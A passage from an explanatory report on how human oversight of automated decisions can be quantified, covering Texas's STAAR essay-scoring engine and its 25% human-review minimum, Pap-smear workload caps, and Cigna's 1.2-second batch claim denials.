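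To claim synergy, a district would need to know how often the counsellor is wrong without the tool, which the two-district table doesn't show. District A's remaining error is 1%. If its counsellor would get 4% of placements wrong by herself, she and the tool are better together. If she would get only 0.5% wrong, the district would make fewer mistakes by switching the tool off. A rule requiring her to record her own choice before seeing the tool's would provide her error rate with little extra work, as long as the district checks those choices against reference judgements.

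The framework covers the severity of harm as well as its likelihood, but remaining error does not measure severity. An error counts the same whether the student can change courses after two weeks or never gets another chance to take advanced maths. A district could count the more serious error as, say, five ordinary ones, but it cannot determine by measurement whether five is the right number.

The seminar's report, *Challenges of Human Oversight* (edited by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), acknowledges a similar limit. One working group concluded that any threshold for "sufficient" oversight requires a judgement about what ought to be acceptable. Another proposed measures for the organisation, the overseers, the AI system, the technology that supports oversight, and the interventions. These include costs, the overseers' knowledge and mental workload, the AI's performance with and without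 oversight, and the time it takes to resolve a problem. The group suggested no values for these measures, so a legislator could use the list to decide what to count but would have to find the values elsewhere.

Gaube and colleagues also offer a template for documenting who oversees what, and tried it in hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed that two overseers might each leave the responsibility to the other. A school that assigned two reviewers to every placement could have the same problem and still report excellent coverage. The trials show that the template helps people think through their oversight arrangements, but the researchers did not test whether overseers then caught more errors.

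### What happens when a measure becomes a target

A measure can be a good sign of careful review until people's jobs depend on it. Careful counsellors probably spend longer on a file than careless ones, so a researcher who secretly timed them might learn which were careful. Once the district requires five minutes per file, careless counsellors will also take five minutes, and review time will no longer distinguish the two groups. This problem is often called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

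Australia's Robodebt scheme shows the harm a badly chosen target can do. Between 2016 and 2019, the scheme compared tax records with the income welfare recipients had reported, and sent out debt notices when the two didn't match. Employees were formally responsible for reviewing the notices. According to the EDPS, investigations found that many processed them without proper review, influenced by internal policies and targets that put the number of notices above their accuracy. A coverage target could have the same effect on a counsellor with 1,000 placements to finish before the summer. Gaube and colleagues also warn of productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly.

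Defenders of numerical rules can reply that a district should pair measures so that the easy way to improve one worsens the other. A counsellor can raise her detection rate by objecting more often, but this will also raise her false override rate. If a rule requires her to catch at least 80% of wrong recommendations and override no more than 2% of correct ones, she needs a *d′* of about 2.9. District B's counsellor, whose *d′* is 0.9, can't meet both limits by changing how often she objects. A minimum coverage also works better with a maximum caseload, because the district then has to provide enough reviewers instead of making one person click faster.

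Pairing the detection rate with the false override rate can't prevent every kind of manipulation. A test full of obvious cases would improve both rates, because the counsellor could easily tell absurd recommendations from sensible ones. Someone other than the district or the vendor therefore needs to choose the cases, or at least check how hard they are.

Langer, Lazar and Baum argue that without concrete standards, virtually any form of oversight could count as compliant, and organisations could justify whatever they had done as the best possible option. They compare two ways to test compliance. An auditor can use a checklist, with items such as overseer training and a stop button, or measure how many errors the overseer catches. Checklists are cheap, but oversight that doesn't work may pass. Measurement costs more and needs people who know how to run such studies.

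They suggest combining the two, for instance by measuring performance when a checklist doesn't give a clear enough result. District B shows a weakness in that arrangement. Its counsellor could have the right training, a working override button, 100% coverage and 50 documented overrides. The checklist would then give a clear result, so nobody would measure performance and discover the 190 wrong placements.

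## Has a school system already put a number on human review?

Texas has had a minimum rate of human review since December 2023. Its public school students take the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR) from third grade through high school, and a computer program called the automated scoring engine marks most of their written answers. At least 25% of the answers in each grade, subject and course then go to trained human scorers, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023). People score every answer on the Spanish version of the tests.

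The state adopted the engine to save money. A 2023 redesign gave the tests six to seven times as many written answers, and The Texas Tribune reported that the engine would save $15 million to $20 million a year and cut the number of temporary scorers from about 6,000 to fewer than 2,000. The agency later gave The Austin Chronicle different figures, with almost 10,000 of about 15,000 scorers cut and a net saving of about $9.8 million.

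STAAR results largely determine the A–F grade that the state gives each school and district. If a school fails for five years in a row, the state must close it or replace the district's elected board. High school students also commonly meet one of the graduation requirements by reaching a minimum STAAR score.

### Which answers a person reads

The engine first scores every answer, and a set of rules then decides which ones go to people. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a technical study of the reading and writing tests, describes the rules in order:

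1. Answers that fail a basic check get a zero, and no person reads them. These include blank answers, essays of eight words or fewer, essays that copy at least 80% of their text from the test, and longer answers written mainly in Spanish.
2. About 10% of answers go to human scorers at random.
3. Unusual answers go to expert scorers. The engine may not recognise much of the vocabulary, for example, or it may have given a very short essay a surprisingly high score.
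4. Answers on which the engine's confidence falls below the 10th percentile go to human scorers.

The confidence figure comes from a separate statistical model that estimates how likely the engine's score is to match a person's. Because the cut-off is a percentile, people read roughly the same share of answers whatever the engine's accuracy. If the engine is excellent on one question and mediocre on another, people still read about a tenth of the answers to each.

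Human scorers never see the engine's score, which protects them from automation bias, and their score is always final. They must pass a qualifying test before they start. Two people read each essay that reaches this stage, and an expert settles any difference of more than one point. One person reads each short answer, and a second person also reads a quarter of them.

In spring 2024 the system handled 9,690,388 answers. The agency's introduction to the study reports that 28.2% went to people and that the engine scored 72.2% alone, which adds up to more than 100%. A later page gives the engine's share as 71.8%, which matches the detailed counts.

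| What happened to the answer | Short answers | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| A person scored it after random selection | 9.8% | 9.0% |
| A person scored it because it was unusual | 1.6% | 3.7% |
| A person scored it because confidence was low | 16.3% | 16.5% |
| It got an automatic zero | about 1.8% | about 10.0% |
| It kept the engine's score | about 70% | about 61% |

The low-confidence shares are well above 10% because two versions of the engine each flagged the tenth of answers they scored with the least confidence. The agency starts the test season with an engine trained on earlier answers, retrains it on some of the new answers, and then scores everything again.

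One essay in ten got an automatic zero. In third grade it was nearly one in six, mostly because the essays were too short. No one needs to read a blank page, but an essay with 80% copied text could still contain some original work. The random sample apparently excluded essays with automatic zeros, since it made up 9.0% of all essays, which is almost exactly 10% of those without automatic zeros. The study's agreement figures therefore wouldn't show errors in the copying check.

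The unusual answers show how the agency could test such a check. Between 97% and 100% of the answers that the engine flagged for unfamiliar vocabulary got a zero from experts, so the agency is considering whether people need to read these at all. Essays flagged for unusual scores got a wide range of marks, which is a good reason to keep sending them to people.

### Did Texas meet its own number?

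Unlike Oklahoma's duty to review, the Texas rule can be checked against the study's figures. The agency promised that people would score at least 25% of the answers in each course. They scored 28.2% statewide, but on the tenth-grade English test they scored 340,614 of 1,378,504, or 24.7%, which is about 4,000 answers short.

Whether this is a breach depends on whether automatic zeros count towards the total. If they are excluded because they don't need scoring, coverage for the course rises to about 26%. The agency's wording, "at least 25 percent of student responses", seems to include them. Such a small shortfall would hardly have affected students, but anyone who writes a similar rule should say which answers the percentage applies to.

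The 25% also tells nobody whether the scores are any good. For that, the agency uses three statistics that compare the engine with people.

### Three ways to measure agreement

*Exact agreement* is the share of answers to which two markers give the same score. A one-point difference lowers it as much as a five-point difference.

*Quadratic weighted kappa* (QWK) takes the size of the differences into account by squaring them, so a two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference. It also allows for agreement by luck:

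QWK = 1 − (average squared difference between the two markers) ÷ (average squared difference if their scores were paired at random)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

The *standardized mean difference* (SMD) shows whether one marker is more generous overall. It is the difference between the two markers' average scores, divided by the typical spread of the scores. A value of 0 means the averages are equal.

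Suppose a person marks ten answers, each out of 2, and gives three zeros, four ones and three twos. The table shows three engines whose marks differ from the person's in different ways.

| Where the engine differs | Exact agreement | QWK | SMD (size) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It raises one 0 to 1 and one 1 to 2 | 80% | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| It raises one 0 to 1 and lowers one 1 to 0 | 80% | 0.83 | 0 |
| It raises one 0 to 2 | 90% | 0.67 | 0.26 |

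In the first row, the scores for two of the ten answers differ by one point, so the average squared difference is 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2. Random pairing would give 1.2, so the QWK is 1 − 0.2 ÷ 1.2, or about 0.83. The engine in the second row agrees just as well, but its two differences cancel out, so it doesn't score too high on average. The engine in the third row has the highest exact agreement but the lowest QWK, because its only difference is large.

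For short answers, Texas requires the engine's exact agreement with the final human score to be no more than 5.25 percentage points below the agreement between two human scorers. The engine's quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) may be no more than 0.10 below the human scorers' QWK, and its standardized mean difference (SMD) may not exceed 0.15 in either direction. For total essay scores, the QWK must be at least 0.70, with the same limit on SMD. The agency took these limits from earlier work on automated scoring. They set a standard for the engine by comparing it with people, but they don't measure how well the human scorers do their job, although the study reports how often those scorers agree with one another.

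### What the spring 2024 study found

In the random sample, the engine gave short answers the same score as people 87.1% of the time on average, and two people agreed with each other 84.8% of the time. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), a measure of agreement, was 0.86 between the engine and people and 0.82 between two people. All 16 short-answer questions and all eight essays met the standards.

Part of the engine's lead over human readers comes from how the agency compared them. It measured the engine against the final score, which an expert had settled wherever two readers disagreed, but measured each reader against one other reader. Also, up to 29% of the short answers in the random sample had been used to retrain and check the engine, so it had already seen some of them.

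The agency also tested the engine on answers it had held back from training. One tenth-grade question failed this test because the engine matched people 77.0% of the time, while two people matched each other 84.1% of the time, a gap of 7.1 points. It failed even though the test favored the engine, since the retraining data consisted mainly of answers on which two human readers had agreed, and those are presumably easier to score. The same question passed in the full random sample, where the gap was 4.6 points.

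The engine agreed with human readers much less often on essays. The score for ideas runs from 0 to 6. Depending on the grade, the engine matched the human total on 49% to 59% of essays and was at least two points off on 7% to 13%. The QWK for ideas was still between 0.86 and 0.92, because most differences were a single point and the scores were widely spread. The agency sets no minimum for exact agreement on these totals because it has no second pair of readers to compare with. An engine can therefore differ from the human total on half of all essays and still pass.

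#### Low-confidence answers

Sending the low-confidence answers to people worked largely as intended. Among these, the engine's exact agreement on short answers fell to 72.5%, and its scoring missed the standards on most questions. Two people also agreed with each other less often, at 78.9%, so the engine was picking out answers that are hard for anyone to score.

The engine disagreed with people on 12.9% of short answers in the random sample and 27.5% in the low-confidence group. These rates give a rough estimate of how many disagreements the routing sends to a person. The low-confidence group made up about 17% of the short answers that passed the basic checks but contained about 36% of the disagreements, and the random sample picked up another 10%. More than half of the disagreements, on roughly 440,000 answers, were never read by a person, so the engine's score stood. Many of these wouldn't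 be clear mistakes, given how often two people disagree, but the engine was fairly confident about all of them.

For correcting scores, confidence-based routing is therefore a much better use of readers' time than random selection, but only the random sample shows how often the engine's high-confidence scores are wrong.

#### Student groups

The agency repeated the comparison for girls, boys, Black, Latino and White students, students from low-income families, and emergent bilingual students, who are still learning English. For every group, all the essays and one-point questions met the standards. One two-point question, the same tenth-grade question that had failed on the held-back answers, narrowly missed the standard for exact agreement among boys and emergent bilingual students. (The study's text contradicts itself about emergent bilingual students, but its detailed results show the miss.)

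These results are reassuring about the answers the engine scored normally. They don't cover automatic zeros, which the agency removed before comparing the groups, and that exclusion may matter. Emergent bilingual students wrote 26.8% of the sampled answers to one ninth-grade short question but only 24.0% of the sampled ninth-grade essays, probably because the basic checks removed more of their essays. Those zeros may all have been deserved, but a fairness study should check them.

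### The dispute over rescored tests

If a district or parent doubts a score, the district can ask for a person to rescore the answer. The Texas Education Agency charges $50 if the score doesn't improve, according to its *Reporting Events* page. Dallas submitted 5,420 tests for rescoring in 2025, and 35% received higher scores, according to The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). The year before, scores rose on about 43% of more than 4,600 tests. The district's superintendent said that after two years she considered the results a pattern rather than an outlier.

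Other districts followed. Requests to rescore reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026, according to KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026). The state raised more than 13,300 scores in response to the 2026 requests.

The Dallas district chose which tests to send, and it had good reason to choose those whose scores were most likely to rise, so its figure can't show that the engine gets a third of all scores wrong. Suppose a district has 10,000 tests and the engine has scored 500 of them too low. If staff send 1,000 that look suspicious and 350 of those go up, the success rate is 35%, although only 5% of the district's tests were scored too low.

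Results from the San Antonio area show how much it matters which tests a district sends for rescoring. KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026) gives Schertz-Cibolo-Universal City's report that 144 of its 597 tests (24%) changed score. In Somerset, three out of four did. Northside sent 60 tests from one school, and three reached a higher performance level, which is a stricter measure than a higher score. North East, another San Antonio district, sent none after working out that new scores wouldn't help its students' results or its schools' ratings.

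These figures are also a poor measure of the error rate. In 2025 the agency didn't let a rescore lower a student's mark, so scores that were too high never showed up. That rule makes ordinary disagreement look like error. If a second reader would mark 15% of essays higher and 15% lower, rescoring all of them would raise 15% and leave the rest unchanged, even if the first marker had done nothing unusual. In his July 2025 opinion against a group of districts that had challenged the scoring in court, Chief Justice Scott Brister similarly said that a rescore can show that the engine and a person disagreed, but not necessarily which was right.

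Of the scores raised in 2026, people had given 42% and the engine 58%. In 2024 people had scored only 28% of answers, so if that share was similar in 2026, human scores were over-represented among those raised. This doesn't prove that people are worse markers, because they get the borderline and unusual answers. It also isn't known how many of the submitted tests people and the engine had each scored.

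The agency's main defence has the opposite weakness. It relies on a count of successful appeals, which misses the errors that nobody challenged. The agency stresses that the raised scores are a tiny fraction of all tests, and they are only about 0.4% (13,300 out of more than 3.2 million).

Some of the Dallas results are harder to explain by selection and ordinary disagreement. The district submitted about 450 third-grade tests in 2025, and 85% received higher scores. In nearly 40% of cases, the score rose by at least four points out of ten. Statewide, scores also rose on about 70% of the third-grade tests that districts submitted. In spring 2024, the engine's third-grade scores had been close to human scores on average, but for a different essay. The best evidence would be the 2025 random sample for the same essay, because no district chose which answers went into it and the human scorers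 didn't know the engine's scores.

The Texas Tribune reported that about 27,200 students got extra credit in a separate regrading in September 2026, after experts reviewed "text entry" questions, which students answer by typing a number, a word or a short phrase. An expert might accept "ferst" for "first", for example. The agency said its scoring engine had not graded any of these answers, so the regrading has no bearing on the engine's accuracy. The review covered more than 1.6 million exams and did not depend on complaints from districts. It raised the scores of about twice as many students as the districts' requests had.

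### Where the 25% comes from

The agency appears to have chosen the 25% figure itself. The figure appears in the agency's description of the scoring process, and no Texas law is known to require it. It's unclear whether the state's contracts with Cambium Assessment, which runs the engine, and Pearson, which also works on the scoring, include it.

Neither that description nor the spring 2024 study gives a reason for choosing 25% instead of 15% or 40%. Before adopting the engine, the agency tested it by having it rescore spring 2023 answers that people had already scored, according to ESC Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts*. If the agency has published a reason for the 25% figure, it may be in the study of that test or in a set of slides answering key questions. Texas Education Agency's *Hybrid Scoring Resources Available* (2024) announced both.

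The spring 2024 study suggests that the 25% minimum isn't based on the engine's error rate. The agency was considering using only the retrained engine to pick out low-confidence answers, which would send fewer of them to people. It said it could keep the total at 25% by raising the confidence cut-off or enlarging the random sample. The agency would therefore be adjusting the routing to meet a percentage it had already set. Nothing in the rule would change the minimum if the engine became much better or much worse.

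The agency told The Austin Chronicle that it pauses scoring, reprograms the engine and rescores every affected answer if the engine doesn't match human scoring well enough. This is arguably more important for students than the 25%, because it means the daily comparison with human scores can lead to corrections. David DeMatthews, an education professor at the University of Texas at Austin, worries that such monitoring could lapse, because people tend to stop checking over time.

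### What applies now

The 25% rule is no longer the only one. Since December 2025, human scorers have automatically rescored the essay of any student whose reading test is one point short of the next performance level. House Bill 8, a state law passed in 2025, requires automatic rescoring for certain reading tests from the 2027–28 school year, and the Texas Education Agency started early, according to its *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*. Texas will therefore have a legal requirement for human scoring, but it will be triggered by how close a student is to a performance-level boundary rather than by a percentage.

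This has people reread the essays where one more point would change a student's result, whether or not the engine was confident. That can be a lot of work. Northside told KSAT that automatic rescoring affected 23% of its reading tests in grades 3 to 8. The Texas Education Agency's *Additional STAAR Reports* describes a report that gives districts the old and new essay scores, so they can calculate how often a second reading changes the score.

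However, the rule helps only students just below a boundary. A student one point above it because of a generous score gets no second reading. If rescores still can't lower a mark, the process will raise pass rates slightly even when the original scores were right on average. A state may reasonably decide that wrongly failing a student is worse than wrongly passing one, but the higher pass rate wouldn't be evidence that the engine had scored too harshly. Some districts have already adapted. One told reporters that it now submits students who are two points short.

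This arrangement may not last long. House Bill 8 will replace STAAR with three shorter tests a year from 2027–28, according to Texas Public Radio's *STAAR scores are out* (2026). The new tests will adapt to each student's earlier answers, so students will see different questions. Depending on how the written questions work, the agency may have fewer answers to each one for training and checking an engine. It isn't yet clear whether the 25% minimum will carry over.

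### A stricter line, and a smaller system

England has taken a stricter position on exams. Ofqual, the regulator whose statistical model caused the 2020 dispute over A-level grades, said in 2024 that using AI as the sole marker of students' work would not comply with its rules. The Texas system would break this rule for the 71.8% of answers that only the engine scored. Ofqual's position is easier to state than a percentage, but it doesn't specify how much of the marking a person must do.

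The invented district could try the Texas method on its 1,000 maths placements. Without seeing the tool's recommendations, the counsellor would place about 100 students chosen at random, about 100 whose placements the tool was least confident about, and a few with unusual records. The tool would place everyone else. She would have far more time for each file than if she reviewed all 1,000, but the district would breach Oklahoma's duty to review every output, and most of the placements would count as solely automated under the UK regulator's draft guidance.

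The district would also find it harder to judge the results. Texas can compare its engine's scores with those of pairs of trained scorers who have marked thousands of the same answers. If the tool agreed with the counsellor on 87 of the 100 random files, the district couldn't tell whether that was a good rate until a second counsellor had placed the same students independently.

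## How do medical laboratories and health insurers count human review?

American medical laboratories have had numerical rules for human review for much longer than Texas has. In a Pap test, a laboratory worker called a cytotechnologist checks cells from a woman's cervix under a microscope for any that look abnormal. Most slides are normal, so the few abnormal ones are easy to miss, and a missed abnormality can turn into cancer.

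In November 1987, The Wall Street Journal reported on "Pap mills," laboratories that gave their staff an incentive to rush. Paxton (2010), in *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, credits the article with helping to bring about the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA), a 1988 federal law. A pathologist told Paxton that before the law, some laboratories paid cytotechnologists by the case or gave them quotas of more than 200 slides a day.

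### The rule for cervical smears

The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, sets out what a laboratory must do under section 493.1274:

| What the laboratory counts | What the regulation requires |
|---|---|
| Cases that the first screener calls negative | A second qualified person re-examines at least 10% before the results go out |
| Slides that the first screener calls abnormal | A technical supervisor, usually a pathologist, confirms every one |
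| Slides per person | At most 100 in 24 hours, at all workplaces combined, over no less than eight hours |
| Each person's own limit | The supervisor sets it from that person's performance and reassesses it at least every six months |
| Past negative slides of a patient who now has a serious abnormality or cancer | The laboratory re-examines all those from the previous five years that it still has |
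| Records | Slides and hours per person per day, first and second readings, and yearly statistics |

Laboratories must choose the 10% at random from the whole caseload, but must also include patients with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer. The regulation doesn't say how many of each, so a laboratory could fill most of the sample with high-risk patients, and the sample would then be a poor guide to ordinary cases. Texas avoids this problem by keeping its random sample separate from the high-risk cases. The Illinois General Assembly's *Administrative Code* limits high-risk slides to half of the 10%. It also applies the 10% requirement to each cytotechnologist, so a laboratory can't meet it by rechecking only the work of its best people.

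The workload cap is proportional to the hours worked. Someone may examine 50 slides in four hours at the microscope, or 25 in two. The cap therefore also sets a minimum average time of 4.8 minutes per slide. One inspector told Paxton that a laboratory that examines only one slide a year could break the rule by examining it in four minutes.

The regulation calls 100 slides "an absolute maximum" and forbids laboratories to use it as a performance target. The supervisor is supposed to set a lower limit for anyone who can't work accurately at that speed, and that limit is equally binding on the laboratory. But the same inspector estimated that 95% to 99% of cytotechnologists had the maximum as their personal limit. This suggests that many supervisors adopted the legal maximum by default, though some screeners may have worked accurately enough to justify it.

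Inspectors can check compliance with the cap using simple arithmetic. If somebody exceeded it, the laboratory must have all of that day's slides examined again and prove it did so before it can pass the inspection. This penalty is useful because it repairs some of the possible harm. But the inspector said he had never seen a laboratory discover a breach by itself, and he blamed forms that recorded the number of slides without making it easy to divide by the hours spent examining them. Inspectors were still finding problems with record-keeping in 2024, when they cited at least two laboratories for lacking written procedures to record how many slides people examined and how many hours they took.

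### Counting a slide that a computer has searched first

The limit of 100 slides was based on a person searching each whole slide. In 2003 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical devices, cleared a machine that searches each slide first and picks out 22 small areas for the cytotechnologist to look at. A second machine, cleared in 2008, picks out ten. If these areas look normal, she can call the slide negative without searching the rest, but if something looks wrong, she has to review the whole slide.

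Gagnon's *Introduction to Semi-Automated Cytology Workload* (2012) gives the machines' original limits as 200 and 170 slides. The instructions didn't explain how to count a slide that got both kinds of review. Federal inspectors and inspectors from the College of American Pathologists counted differently, so a laboratory could pass one inspection and fail the other with the same records. The College's inspectors accepted up to 200 machine-assisted slides as long as the laboratory recorded manual work separately.

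In 2010 the FDA and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which enforces the laboratory rules, agreed on a single formula:

0.5 × (slides with fields of view only) + 1 × (slides with full manual review only) + 1.5 × (slides with both) ≤ 100

A cytotechnologist who finds nothing suspicious can therefore still review 200 slides in a day. If 25 slides also need a full review, her limit falls to 150, and if 50 do, it falls to 100. The formula allows her more time per slide when the machine and her first look lead to more full reviews.

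It also gives a cytotechnologist close to her limit an incentive to judge a doubtful slide normal, because asking for a full review raises the slide's count from 0.5 to 1.5 and reduces the number of slides she can finish. Some people in the field told Paxton's inspector that a slide with both reviews should count as one, because the first look already gives the screener an impression. That would weaken the incentive but leave her less time for the slides most likely to contain disease.

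### Why people disputed the numbers

A pathologist who chaired a professional committee told Paxton that the original numbers had been "decided upon without any scientific backing". The FDA took the limits for the machines from clinical trials, but those limits were even more controversial.

In 2011 a task force of the American Society of Cytopathology recommended that a laboratory's cytotechnologists average no more than 70 slides a day, counted with the new formula, and the other main professional bodies endorsed this. The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Advisory Committee (CLIAC), which advises the US government, debated the recommendation in February 2012, and its *Summary Report* (2012) records the arguments. Tarik Elsheikh, who presented the recommendation, said the federal limits were unrealistically high and that the higher limits for machine-assisted screening had encouraged people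 to work faster without finding more disease. FDA officials replied that their studies hadn't shown a difference in accuracy between the manual and machine-assisted workloads. They also said that screeners had done significantly worse in the afternoon than in their first four hours, which is a reason to limit the length of a session as well as the daily number of slides.

Other committee members doubted the case for a lower cap. One said nobody had shown that laboratories were exceeding the existing limit, and that the problem might be managers who treated it as a target. Another said laboratories are businesses that have to balance workload against profit. Elsheikh conceded that the surveys he cited left out the large commercial laboratories that do most of the country's Pap tests. Roberson (2012), in comments from a cytotechnologists' society, pointed out that the 100-slide limit predates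 automated screening, and asked for enough flexibility to accommodate new technology.

The committee didn't endorse a limit of 70 slides. It asked for standard criteria for setting each person's limit. It also warned that a lower general limit could improve quality but delay results, raise costs and make tests harder to get. The federal maximum is still 100 slides.

New York has had a stricter default limit of 80 gynecologic slides a day, which was already in New York State's *2022 New York Laws* (2022). But the New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026), a set of revisions proposed in August, would apparently raise the limit to 100 and require at least eight hours spent examining slides. It would also delete a provision that lets laboratory directors approve up to 96 slides for people with a good record. Any screener could then have a limit of 100,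 though the laboratory would still have to base each person's limit on performance and reassess it at least every six months. Reassessment would remain every three months during the first year for someone new to a machine.

### Did the cap and the recheck prevent missed disease?

The chair quoted by Paxton called workload limits one of the key reasons cytology had improved since 1988, and considered them much more effective than the tests screeners have to take. Those tests use slides on which almost everyone agrees, so in her view they don't identify people who perform badly in their daily work. She also said recent studies had found that screeners miss more as their workload rises, which makes it plausible that a cap helps.

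This is informed opinion, not a measurement of the workload limit's effect. Laboratories also adopted automated screening, better ways of preparing slides, and tests for the virus that causes most cervical cancer, so comparing the years before and after the limit isn't enough to show that it caused the improvement. There is even less evidence for setting the limit at 100 rather than 80 or 70.

A more basic limitation is that the 10% recheck can't correct many errors, because it skips 90% of the negatives. Suppose a laboratory examines 10,000 cases, of which 500 are abnormal, and its screeners find 450 of those. They call the other 9,550 cases negative, including the 50 they missed. A random tenth of the negatives, 955 cases, will contain about five of the 50. If the second reader spots four of them, 46 women will still get the wrong result.

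The recheck isn't much better at identifying a weak screener. If ten people share this work equally, each will miss about five abnormal cases, and the recheck of each screener's negatives will include one of those misses about half the time. For a screener who misses twice as many, the recheck will include one on average. A supervisor who reassesses limits every six months would need far more cases to tell the two screeners apart.

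Gill (2012), in *Automated Cytology Workload*, adds that the second reader is also a person looking for rare cells, and will miss many of them for the same reasons as the first. Suppose two laboratories each handle 1,000 abnormal slides and recheck every negative. The first laboratory's screeners find 900 abnormal slides, and its second readers catch half of the 100 they missed. The second laboratory's screeners find only 800, and its second readers catch a quarter of the 200 they missed. Both laboratories will report the 50 misses their second readers caught, although the second laboratory's screeners missed twice as many slides.

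Gill, an independent consultant, thinks laboratories have little incentive to recheck well, because a poor second reading makes the first one look good. He cites a laboratory that rechecked 200,000 Pap tests in three months and found no errors in the work of 33 of its 65 cytotechnologists. That is about 3,000 rechecked tests per person, which would have included about 16 missed cases at the error rate in the invented laboratory above. Gill suspects that the second readers weren't looking hard enough, which seems at least as likely as the 33 being excellent.

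The five-year look-back is a more efficient way to find serious mistakes because it starts with women now known to have disease. But the laboratory learns little from it about women whose disease has not been discovered. The reviewer also knows that the patient became ill, and could therefore see an abnormality on the old slide that a careful screener might reasonably have passed over.

### Seconds per denied claim

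Health insurance shows what can happen when the law requires a professional to review decisions but doesn't limit how many she reviews in an hour. In many US states, a doctor employed by the insurer must review a claim before the insurer can reject it on medical grounds. In March 2023, the non-profit newsroom ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

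The denials came from a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software compared the test or treatment on a claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. When they didn't match, the claim went to a company doctor, who could sign a batch of denials electronically without opening a patient's file. A former Cigna doctor said that 50 denials took ten seconds. According to an internal scorecard, one medical director denied 121,000 claims in the two months.

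The 1.2-second figure comes from Cigna's own documents, which tracked how fast its doctors worked. After the story was published, Cigna gave ProPublica four objections, and ProPublica reported all of them in a follow-up article. Cigna did not dispute the figure in any of them. It objected, for instance, that the story had described denials of payment as denials of care and had given the impression that PxDx handled every claim. ProPublica replied that the story had done neither.

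Cigna has since published a longer defence, which gives no other figure for review time. Cigna describes PxDx as simple code matching, without algorithms or AI, for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It says that 94% of the claims go through automatically, and that a doctor can resubmit a rejected claim with a different diagnosis code. The 94% is relevant to whether PxDx is fair overall, but it doesn't change the 1.2-second average, which covers only denied claims.

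Cigna and its critics also disagree about whether anyone reviewed these claims. Cigna says its medical directors review claims whose codes don't match. According to Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*, the company says each claim is reviewed individually and no more than 50 are sent to a physician at a time. But the former executive whose team built the system told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviews them. A doctor may have nothing to add if the software applies a clear payment rule correctly. The problem is that the company presents the result as a doctor's judgement. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a $350 blood test that confirmed the vitamin D deficiency his own doctor suspected. He then received a letter signed by a medical director saying the test wasn't medically necessary. An outside reviewer decided in his favour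 seven months after the test.

A cap like the one for laboratories would have made this way of working impossible. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours, less than a third of one doctor's working time over two months. At the laboratory minimum of 4.8 minutes each, they would take 24,000 hours, which would require about 70 doctors working full time over the same period. Reviewing a claim for a vitamin D test shouldn't take as long as reading a Pap slide, but even 30 seconds per claim would add up to 2,500 hours.

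Such a rule might also change which claims an insurer contests. Former executives told ProPublica that a conventional denial can cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it had been cheaper to pay small claims without looking at them. When Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list, it expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 per denial, and a proper review could easily have cost more. The insurer would then pay more claims, including some for tests patients didn't need, and somebody would have to bear that cost.

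Appeals wouldn't have revealed much, because few people file them. A Cigna document estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. The rate for health insurance generally may be even lower. PBS cites federal data showing that customers appealed about 0.2% of more than 49 million denials in 2021.

Patients have challenged the practice in court. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the plaintiffs in a California case describe thousands of denials made in bulk "without meaningful medical review". Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that a judge let part of the suit continue but found that the plaintiffs hadn't alleged enough to support their claims for denied benefits. The judge allowed them to amend those claims. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents,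 according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). On October 30 the plaintiffs asked to represent a class of 3 million people, as Hoff reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026). If the case gets that far, a court may have to decide how much review is enough.

### Do the newer insurance laws set a minimum time?

Some states have responded with laws about software. Khan describes a 2026 Washington law that requires a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a healthcare benefit, and a 2025 Texas law that forbids using algorithms to deny benefits. Khan mentions no minimum review time in either law and no duty to report how long reviews take. A physician-review requirement alone may not stop doctors from signing in batches of 50, since Cigna already describes what its doctors do as review.

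An insurer could also argue that such laws don't apply to it. Cigna denies that PxDx involves an algorithm, although ProPublica calls it one. A legislature could avoid this argument by covering every denial that software proposes, however simple the software.

Older and broader standards have the same gap. California's regulations require a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of each claim but contain no number, so a former state insurance commissioner had to rely on judgement when he told ProPublica that it was hard to imagine a review of a few seconds complying. Maryland's insurance regulator similarly said that doctors who rubber-stamped the software's output would have difficulty meeting the state's requirements.

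Reporting might help even without a minimum review time. Cigna's monthly scorecards contained most of what a regulator would have needed, but the public learned the figures only because journalists obtained internal documents. A US House committee later asked Cigna for the number of PxDx denials, in total and for each medical director, and how often patients appealed and won. An inspector who had those counts and the hours each director spent on the denials could have calculated the average of 1.2 seconds per case years earlier.

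### What a school could borrow

A maths placement is as easy to count as a slide or a claim. The invented district could record how many placements its counsellor handled each day and how many hours she spent on them, and reduce her daily limit in proportion to the time her other duties took. A limit of 50 placements for a six-hour day would fall to 16 on a day with four hours of student meetings. The district could also count a quick confirmation as half a placement and a full study of the file as one, but it would have to time some real files before choosing the weights, because counting a slide as half is no guide to how long a student's record takes to review.

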